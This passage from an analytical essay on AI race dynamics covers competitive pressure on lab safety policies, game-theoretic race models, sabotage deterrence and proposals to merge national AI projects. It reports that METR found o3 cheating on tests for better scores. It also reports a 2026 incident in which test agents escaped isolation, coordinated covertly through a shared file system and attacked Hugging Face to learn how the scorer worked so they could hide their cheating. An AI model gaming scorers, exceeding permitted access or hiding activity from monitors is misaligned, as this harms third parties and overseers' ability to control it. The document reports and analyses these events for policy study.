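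OpenAI attached four conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. There is a reasonable argument for the clause, because one more company withholding a dangerous capability may protect nobody once that capability is freely available.

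Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. One difficulty is that several companies could use the same argument. Suppose one careless release creates a 5% chance of a disaster and each later release adds half a percentage point. Each later company could call its own contribution small, but ten such releases would double the risk to 10%. OpenAI would also be judging whether its own adjustment was harmless while it was losing customers to a less careful rival.

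Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not follow the safety procedures they required. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment and included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

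Anthropic openly acknowledged that its rivals influenced its decision to give up its promise to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to more disclosure, including regular risk reports and a procedure for outside review.

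Anthropic's policy change is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company named competition as a reason and damaged its reputation by doing so. But this is only the company's explanation, and competition is a convenient excuse for dropping a promise that has become awkward for other reasons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that attributing the change to competitive pressure was an oversimplification but not wrong. The change also does not show whether Anthropic has since trained a model that the old rule would have stopped, because a company can drop a promise and still take the precaution.

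Semafor reported that Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had suggested, like Amodei, that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. This is weaker evidence than a change in written policy because it does not commit Google DeepMind to anything, but it means that the heads of two leading developers have described slowing down alone as unrealistic.

Policies have also become stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the framework's most dangerous levels, and that it was already adding monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Competition had not weakened, but the evidence of danger had grown, and it included an accident of OpenAI's own.

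### Shorter tests

Several former OpenAI employees have accused the company of rushing its safety work. Jan Leike, a former executive, resigned days after the company launched GPT-4o in 2024, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" work to meet a shipping date, the Sun Journal reported. Saunders left in February 2024, before GPT-4o came out, so his remark is evidence of a general habit rather than of what happened with that model.

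The complaint returned in 2025 with o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering. METR had limited time to test it, and the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a major OpenAI release (TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*). OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It had argued in its framework that month that automated tests would let it check models more often, so a shorter test is not always worse. But automated tests can only look for dangers somebody has thought of, and outside testers need time to find others. Even in the time it had, METR found that o3 had a "high propensity" to cheat on tests to get a better score.

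These cases show haste more clearly than its cause, since a company with no rivals might also rush a product to please its investors. A clearer response to a competitor came in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks and Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling employees to drop other work and improve ChatGPT. The memo shows that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but it does not by itself show that anyone skipped a safety test. An opinionated article in Built In claimed that OpenAI then rushed out GPT-5.2 at the expense of safety.

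### The Hugging Face incident

The cheating that METR saw in o3 reappeared on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but AI agents escaped from it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

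The agents were meant to work alone, but they used a shared file system as a message board. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had used the board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide the cheating from it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

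OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared file system, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

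In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blamed the incident on three failures: training that had rewarded similar cheating, safeguards that it had not extended to internal tests, and a slow response to early warnings. It did not cite competition as a cause. The outside investigation could not have settled whether competition contributed, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, well after it had decided what to monitor. Platformer reported that three outside researchers worked on the investigation over six days, and noted that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much detail.

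There is some circumstantial evidence that competition contributed. OpenAI protected the models it sold much better than the ones it tested internally. It later measured how often models attacked computer infrastructure during the same test, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. The race models predict that developers will economise on precautions like this, which are expensive and invisible to customers.

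A company without rivals might have made the same mistakes. OpenAI had left some safeguards off because it wanted to see what the models could do. It had tested the isolated environment and directed its monitoring at the work it considered most dangerous. If its managers did not foresee what the agents would do, that could explain the mistakes without any pressure from competitors. Records showing that someone had rejected wider monitoring because of its cost, or restarted the tests to meet a deadline, would greatly strengthen the case that competition was to blame. OpenAI's summary of its findings contains no such evidence.

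Axios reported that Anthropic later discovered its models had also breached real systems during tests. Similar failures at two rivals could come from the same competitive pressure, or equally from similar methods and a shared failure to realise how capable the agents had become.

OpenAI's own rules might have required it to stop earlier. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that experts thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI was supposed to pause. OpenAI did not classify them that way, and on 1 September it described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical. A risk threshold restrains a company much less if the company itself decides when it has crossed it.

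### What restraint has cost

After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI did not say how much money or time it had lost, but a company interested only in speed would not have paused training or spent computing power on monitoring.

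The delay to OpenAI's next product, Astra, was short. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed that rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI says it had greatly strengthened Astra's protections by then, which may be true, but the dates alone cannot show whether 27 days was enough.

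OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, before it released Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). So the company was willing to slow down somewhat after an accident, but it had not left the race.

Customers give developers a reason to be careful as well. A business will not keep paying for an agent that damages its files or attacks its suppliers, which may be why OpenAI built strong protections into ChatGPT. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that safety and capability go together, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. But a more powerful model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Customers also cannot reward a precaution that applies only to a model they will never use.

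The law covers some of what customers cannot see. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework that ties parts of its safety practice to requirements in California and the European Union. A company cannot rewrite a statute when a rival pulls ahead, the way Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. American companies must also describe their risks to investors before they sell shares to the public. These duties make concealment riskier for a company, but there is little evidence so far that fear of legal liability has made a frontier developer delay a model.

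### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies safer, an idea he calls the "race to the top". In November 2026, he explained how he thinks it works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, which attracts recruits. When they accept a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He wrote that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

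The mechanism is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. OpenAI produced its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, the year Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which fits his account. But both companies faced the same public worries and new technology, so OpenAI might have written a framework without Anthropic's example. Better evidence would be testimony from Anthropic's rivals that they had changed a practice because they were losing recruits over it.

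Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders would need its sales forecasts and the history of its unreleased models to judge how large those sacrifices were. He also acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but trying to lead speeds up the whole field.

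Some of Amodei's current and former employees put more weight on that conflict. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who still leads a team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei says the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Coxon's account suggests that a belief in responsible development can itself lead staff to hurry.

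Competing to look responsible can also lead companies to follow a bad example. Mowshowitz reported that after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, some observers asked why any other company should make one. A published policy or an outside evaluator can improve a company's reputation, but recruits can reward only the practices they know about, and before July 2026 few applicants could have known which developers monitored their internal tests.

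## When a self-interested rival would hold back

A company or state that cares only about itself still has a reason to take precautions, even ones outsiders never see, because losing control of its AI would ruin it too. Economists and philosophers have recently tried to work out when that reason is strong enough to stop a selfish developer from racing.

### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses does so for long enough to make its AI completely safe, and can still win afterwards. A state that races takes only ordinary precautions, and if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI.

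A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. If control is lost, each state receives −*C*, where *C* is the harm it suffers.

Suppose *W* is 1 and states A and B are equally capable. If both pause or both race, each wins half the time. With one of the paper's settings for how much luck matters, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

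If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, a gain of about 0.32. But racing also gives each win a 15% chance of turning a payoff of 1 into −*C*, a loss of 1 + *C*. The average loss is 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*), which equals the gain when *C* is about 1.6. If *C* is lower, A races even when it is certain that B will pause.

The table gives A's average payoffs on each side of this threshold, calculated from the paper's formulas.

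| What the states do | A's payoff if *C* = 1 | A's payoff if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When *C* is 1, A does better by racing whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, A does better by copying B, so it is an assurance game. Mutual pausing is then stable, but A has to be at least 48% sure that B will pause before it makes sense for A to do so. That threshold falls to 20% when *C* is 5.

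Fear of disaster restrains a state much less when its rival is already racing. If A paused alone, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18%, but the chance of disaster would fall only from 15% to 12%, because B would probably win and could lose control of its AI. A pauses in that situation only if *C* is above about 8.9.

The 2013 race model had no *C*, but payoffs that include *C* can be converted to that model's scale, where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1. A *C* of 1 then corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and a *C* of 3 to an enmity of 0.25. Fearing a disaster more therefore has the same effect as minding a rival's win less.

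A clear lead can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose *C* is still 3, but A is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states do the same thing. A now prefers to pause whatever B does. But B would win only 12% of the time by pausing and 38% by racing, so it races, and the chance of disaster is almost 6%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A cannot end it by being more careful, because it is already as careful as it can be. B would join the pause only if *C* were above about 3.6, or if someone offered it more than a 12% chance of the prize.

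Pausing is easier when luck matters more, because racing then has less effect on who wins. Doubling the model's measure of luck lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe this measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the states always wins, so it measures how unpredictable the winner is.

The biggest simplification is that each state makes a single decision. Real states could pause, watch what their rival did and start again.

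### Two companies that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can move at any speed between a complete pause and a maximum, and can change speed at any time. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not restart.

A safety threshold marks the highest level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies can advance. There is no danger while both companies are at or below it. Once the more capable company passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as that company gets further past it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, which are all they care about.

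The companies can restrain each other by behaving as follows:

- A company that is behind races until it catches up.
- A company that is ahead may run on to a chosen distance above the threshold. It then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up.
- Companies that are level and at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety. If they are slightly above it, both stop and wait.
- Companies that are level but far above the threshold race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

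The leader gives up its lead only because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down. Slowing down would earn the company about 1.5% less than racing, so it races.

Whether this restraint is an equilibrium depends mainly on how dangerous it is to pass the threshold. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by 40% and cuts its rival's by 30%, and safety advances at half that speed. If both companies race, each gains an extra half-year of progress each year. A full year of progress by both would raise each company's profits by a net 10%, so the extra half-year adds only 5% a year. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is more than about 5% a year, both would do better to stay at the threshold.

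But if a company's rival always races, the rival's progress will hurt the company whatever it does. The company's own extra half-year of progress is therefore worth half of 40%, or 20% a year, so racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 20% a year.

| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | The companies race, and cannot stay at the threshold together |
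| 5% to 20% a year | Either mutual racing or mutual restraint |
| Above 20% a year | Mutual restraint, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, which probably matters most, the result depends on what each company expects of the other, as in the assurance game.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, because the companies lose less by waiting for it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the two limits would fall to about 2.5% and 10%. Research that makes a disaster less likely above the threshold instead weakens the reason to wait, so companies might start racing again, which would be another case of risk compensation.

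Hidden progress can also end the restraint. If a company sees only the models that its rival has released, the rival can speed up in secret and build a lead before the company responds. Suppose the companies in this example value profits 15% less for each year they must wait. According to Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a 6% annual risk sustains restraint only if each company discovers the other's progress within about eight months. At 8%, discovery can take about two years, and above 20%, restraint can survive any delay. Evaluators who work inside companies, as METR did briefly at Anthropic, could shorten the delay.

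The companies in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower risks. But the model's companies agree on where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. Real companies don't agree on these things, and one that put the annual risk at 1% would see no reason to wait.

### How the motive for racing becomes a reason to stop

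Fear of military defeat gives governments a motive to race that these companies lack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this fear should make governments cooperate. They reach this conclusion while accepting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

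The race could lead to war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed limited. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it either. Secrecy could help prevent an attack, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave almost no time for safety.

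Good security does not solve the problem. It prevents China from stealing the American research and erasing the lead that the United States paid for, but it also makes a military attack more attractive.

Loss of control is another danger. An AI that can defeat the armed forces of every other country can probably defeat those of its own. Katzke and Futerman also think such an advantage would require a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress or interfere in time. A sudden jump would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

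Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They could use it to stage a coup, even in a country that had joined the race to protect its democracy. A hurried, secret project would make a coup harder to prevent, since legislators and the public would have little chance to decide who should command the AI.

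Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state would need to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back for it to do better by holding back too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

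That low figure depends on a race being almost as bad as being left behind. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, a state has to be 58% sure that its rival will hold back. People who want to race usually believe that being left behind would be terrible and that their own country could win safely. The argument relies on the first belief, so anyone making it has to persuade them that the second is wrong.

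Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a state's decision can depend on what it believes about its rival. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. The United States builds it, because waiting carries twice the risk of the worst outcome. If inspections lowered the chance of China building it to 5%, waiting would be safer, even though the technology would be as dangerous as before.

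*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear of shared ruin restrains states the way fear of nuclear war does. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear attack will probably survive, so it becomes more cautious as the weapons become more destructive. If a first strike had a 10% chance of working and failure meant a loss of 100, the prize would have to be worth at least 900 to justify the attack. If failure meant a loss of 1,000, the prize would have to be worth at least 9,000. But if a state holds back in an AI race, its rival may press on and ruin them both. Making the potential disaster worse therefore does less to deter a state from racing if it thinks its rival will race anyway.

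The danger of war is also uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states have often started preventive wars when they feared a rival would become too strong. But they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. The risk would be higher if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A contest for chips could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

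### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

If states might attack a rival's project anyway, they could use that threat to discourage anyone from starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. MAIM relies on prevention instead of retaliation. A state that sees a rival trying to monopolise superintelligence would disable the project before it succeeded, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

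Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that states could today stop a project in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no people involved. This is the clearest trigger they propose for intervening. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), they note that such a project would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

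If the threat of sabotage works, a state can hold back without trusting its rival's intentions. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. Suppose successful sabotage by B reduces A's 4 to 2. A then does better by holding back if it thinks sabotage is more likely than not to succeed.

But B must also be willing to carry out the threat. B gets 1 if it is left behind. Suppose it gets 2 if it sabotages A's project without starting a war, and −99 if there is a war. Sabotage is then worthwhile only when the chance of war is below about 1%, even if sabotage always works. If B sees a 5% chance that being left behind would lead to domination, its payoff for being left behind falls to −4, as in the earlier example, and it will accept a chance of war of up to about 6%. If it is certain of domination and considers that as bad as war, it will accept almost any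 risk. The threat is therefore most believable from a state desperate enough to start a war.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that China would risk sabotaging American AI projects. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore the threat of sabotage. Sabotage may also not stop a project for long, because a state can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere.

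Another objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state would lose its project whether it obeyed the threat or defied it and was sabotaged, so if it would lose nothing else, it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make racing slower and more expensive, because the state would have to protect its data centres, and that it would encourage the state to choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would delay states, but it doesn't show that they would give up.

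Protecting data centres also creates a danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be far less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But weak security would make the models easier to steal.

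### Knowing when to act

A state willing to sabotage a rival still has to know when to do it. Wildeford and Delaney call this difficulty "salami slicing", because a rival can approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact limit. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has brought the grid down. But a grid failure would be obvious, whereas a company could hand over the last of its research to AI without any visible change in its data centres.

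AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and think China was racing to superintelligence. Or it might monitor China's chips and miss a better Chinese algorithm. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built with much less computing power than its American rivals.

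False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies would raise an alarm 90% of the time if the bid were real and 10% of the time if there were none. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. A rival that knew this might attack first.

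A state also has to act in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that threats of sabotage can work only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project before it secretly advances beyond the permitted level. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic they answer, thinks it might take only days or weeks. No evidence yet settles this, because no company has fully automated its research.

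Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, and clearer warnings between governments could prevent some mistakes. But this makes MAIM more a way of managing a dangerous race than an alternative to one. They hope only that it will last some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

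Several RAND researchers prefer to make coming second less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's early lead in AGI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint. In the race-or-pause model, this means lowering the winner's advantage, *W*. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 for equally capable states, the cost of disaster above which both can pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. The *C* = 1 case then becomes an assurance game without either state having to make threats.

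### Disagreement about the danger

Each of these arguments requires the players to hold certain beliefs about the danger. In the race-or-pause model with equal states and *W* = 1, a state whose rival has paused also pauses if *r* × (1 + *C*) is above about 0.39, where *r* is the state's estimate of the chance that racing would lead to loss of control. This assumes that racing gives the same speed advantage whatever the risk.

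| Estimated chance of losing control | How large *C* must be before pausing pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 15% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 |

Expert opinion covers much of this range. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a reasonable reading of surveys that disagree widely. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. The survey questions were about AI in general, not the extra danger from a state that hurries, so we can't use the answers to tell which row of the table is correct.

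A race can start even if only one side doubts the danger. Suppose A and B both value a disaster at −3, but A estimates the chance of losing control at 15% and B at 5%. B expects a payoff of 0.65 from racing if A pauses, compared with 0.50 from pausing too, and it also does better by racing if A races. A expects B to race, so it races as well. To avoid this, B would have to raise its own estimate of the risk, and telling it how much A fears a disaster would not help.

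Whether a government holds back depends more on what it believes about the power and dangers of superintelligence than on how alarmed it is. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has little reason to race for it or to attack anyone else's project. One that believes in both the power and the dangers has a reason to cooperate. The government most likely to race is one that believes in the power but thinks it can avoid the dangers. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to be slow to believe in superintelligence because they have no experience of it. That might reduce the risk of preventive war for now, but the race will get worse if governments come to believe in the power of superintelligence before its dangers.

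Roussel and colleagues think that concern about the danger is growing. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks. In an October 2025 poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This evidence shows public and diplomatic concern, but not how a government would weigh a disaster against military defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

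Each side also has to know what the other believes. When *C* is 3, A will pause only if it is at least 48% sure that B will too. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is a sceptic who will race regardless, it can be at most 40% sure that B will pause, so it will race even if B is just as frightened as A.

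## Merging one country's developers into a single project

A government can decide how many AI developers compete at home, though it cannot easily change what a foreign rival believes about AI. It could merge the developers into a single national project, or shut down all but the leading one. The remaining project would have no domestic rival, and one authority could order a delay. The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. The project would also control the only advanced AI in the country.

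### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a merger in "The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading companies more or less volunteer to merge, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. The government could direct the companies' work as contractors without owning them, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option.

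Developers may need to delay a dangerous step, which he calls spending some of the lead, and part of his argument is that a merged project could delay for longer than a single company. If the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and seven months ahead of China, it can delay for only two months before another American company overtakes it, whereas a merged project could delay for seven. A merged project might also build a longer lead, because it could use all of the country's chips for one effort.

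Aschenbrenner also thinks that no private company could withstand a determined attempt by Chinese intelligence to steal its models. A government could vet and monitor the researchers, make them work in secure rooms and defend the data centres against physical attack. Without such protection, he argues, an American company's caution would achieve little, because whoever stole its model would decide how carefully to use it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American developers are already "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets, though outsiders can't easily check this.

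Regulation could give separate companies the same instructions, but Aschenbrenner doubts that it would work fast enough. He imagines officials deciding within days whether to postpone a training run by three months, weighing ambiguous safety tests against reports of a Chinese theft. He isn't confident that a government would decide well. The American atomic programme began with a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 and ignored a British report that a bomb was possible. The full effort started only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to the president.

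The atomic bomb programme is the usual model for a national AI project. A US congressional commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Gibbons (2026) warned in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which created an industry where almost none existed, a merged AI project would have to take over companies that already have customers, shareholders and plans of their own.

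### What Washington has done so far

The American government has moved closer to its AI companies without merging them. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders argued for something similar (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a stake soon afterwards, but Anthropic had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

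Shared ownership could soften the domestic race a little. A government with shares in all three companies would gain nothing when one took customers from another. But each company would still have its own executives and secrets, and would still want to release the best model.

In November the administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reported that the aim was to help them compete with China in selling packages of chips and models abroad. The plan would strengthen many separate companies rather than merge them into a single project.

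Opinion outside government is divided. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that the public should not leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for such control.

Three facts count against Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. The government can get much of what it wants through contracts, as it does with fighter jets. American law discourages monopolies. And although the rising cost of training will push some companies out, two can survive if AI brings in more than twice what it costs to build.

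### Whether a merger would calm the race with China

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made those three points in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the fullest analysis of a merger so far. They call development centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Several companies working under strict rules would not count as centralised.

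Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to reduce racing among American companies, though perhaps not by much, because good regulation could restrain separate companies too. A merger would also end any race to the top of the kind Amodei describes, and it would leave no American rival to look for faults in the project's systems.

Their analysis of the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. A country with a bigger lead can pause for longer without losing it, so speeding up now might allow it to go more slowly later. Pooling chips would tend to lengthen the lead. But an official project would probably have more bureaucracy, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do it more efficiently. It could also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's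 advanced chips.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how easily these effects could cancel out. If the reorganisation halves the speed of American research for six months, the lead shrinks by three months. A project that then runs 25% faster than the separate companies did needs a year to regain those three months. If China responds by speeding up 10%, the project needs 20 months, and if China speeds up by 25%, it never regains them. The timing is also a problem, because Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become more valuable than human researchers in 2027. A merger that began now could therefore disrupt American research during the period its supporters most want to control.

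Some readers who commented on the article thought a slower project would be an advantage. One expected centralisation to slow AI massively, and compared it to nuclear fusion, where researchers tried many designs in the 1960s until a single type of large reactor took most of the public money. Others replied that fusion was slow because it needed better magnets and electronics. Davidson and Hadshar's side accepted that delay could give more time for safety work, but preferred slowing down deliberately at the dangerous moment to being slow throughout. General inefficiency would also use up the lead over China that a later pause would need.

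A longer lead helps only if someone is willing to use it to pause. The American government would probably justify a merger by the need to beat China, and officials who had made that argument would find it hard to pause while they were ahead. For example, if separate companies under regulation had a seven-month lead and a 60% chance of using all of it to pause, the pause would average 4.2 months. If a merged project had a ten-month lead but only a 30% chance of using it that way, the average would be three months.

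One commenter argued that a single project would be much easier to stop, because fewer people would need convincing. Another added that if its researchers saw signs of an AI scheming against them, they could halt and investigate without a competitor overtaking them. Both are probably right that a single project could pause more easily, but whether it would want to depends on why the government created it. A merger intended to make AI safe would alarm China less and leave more room for a pause than one intended to beat China, which Davidson and Hadshar's side considered much more likely.

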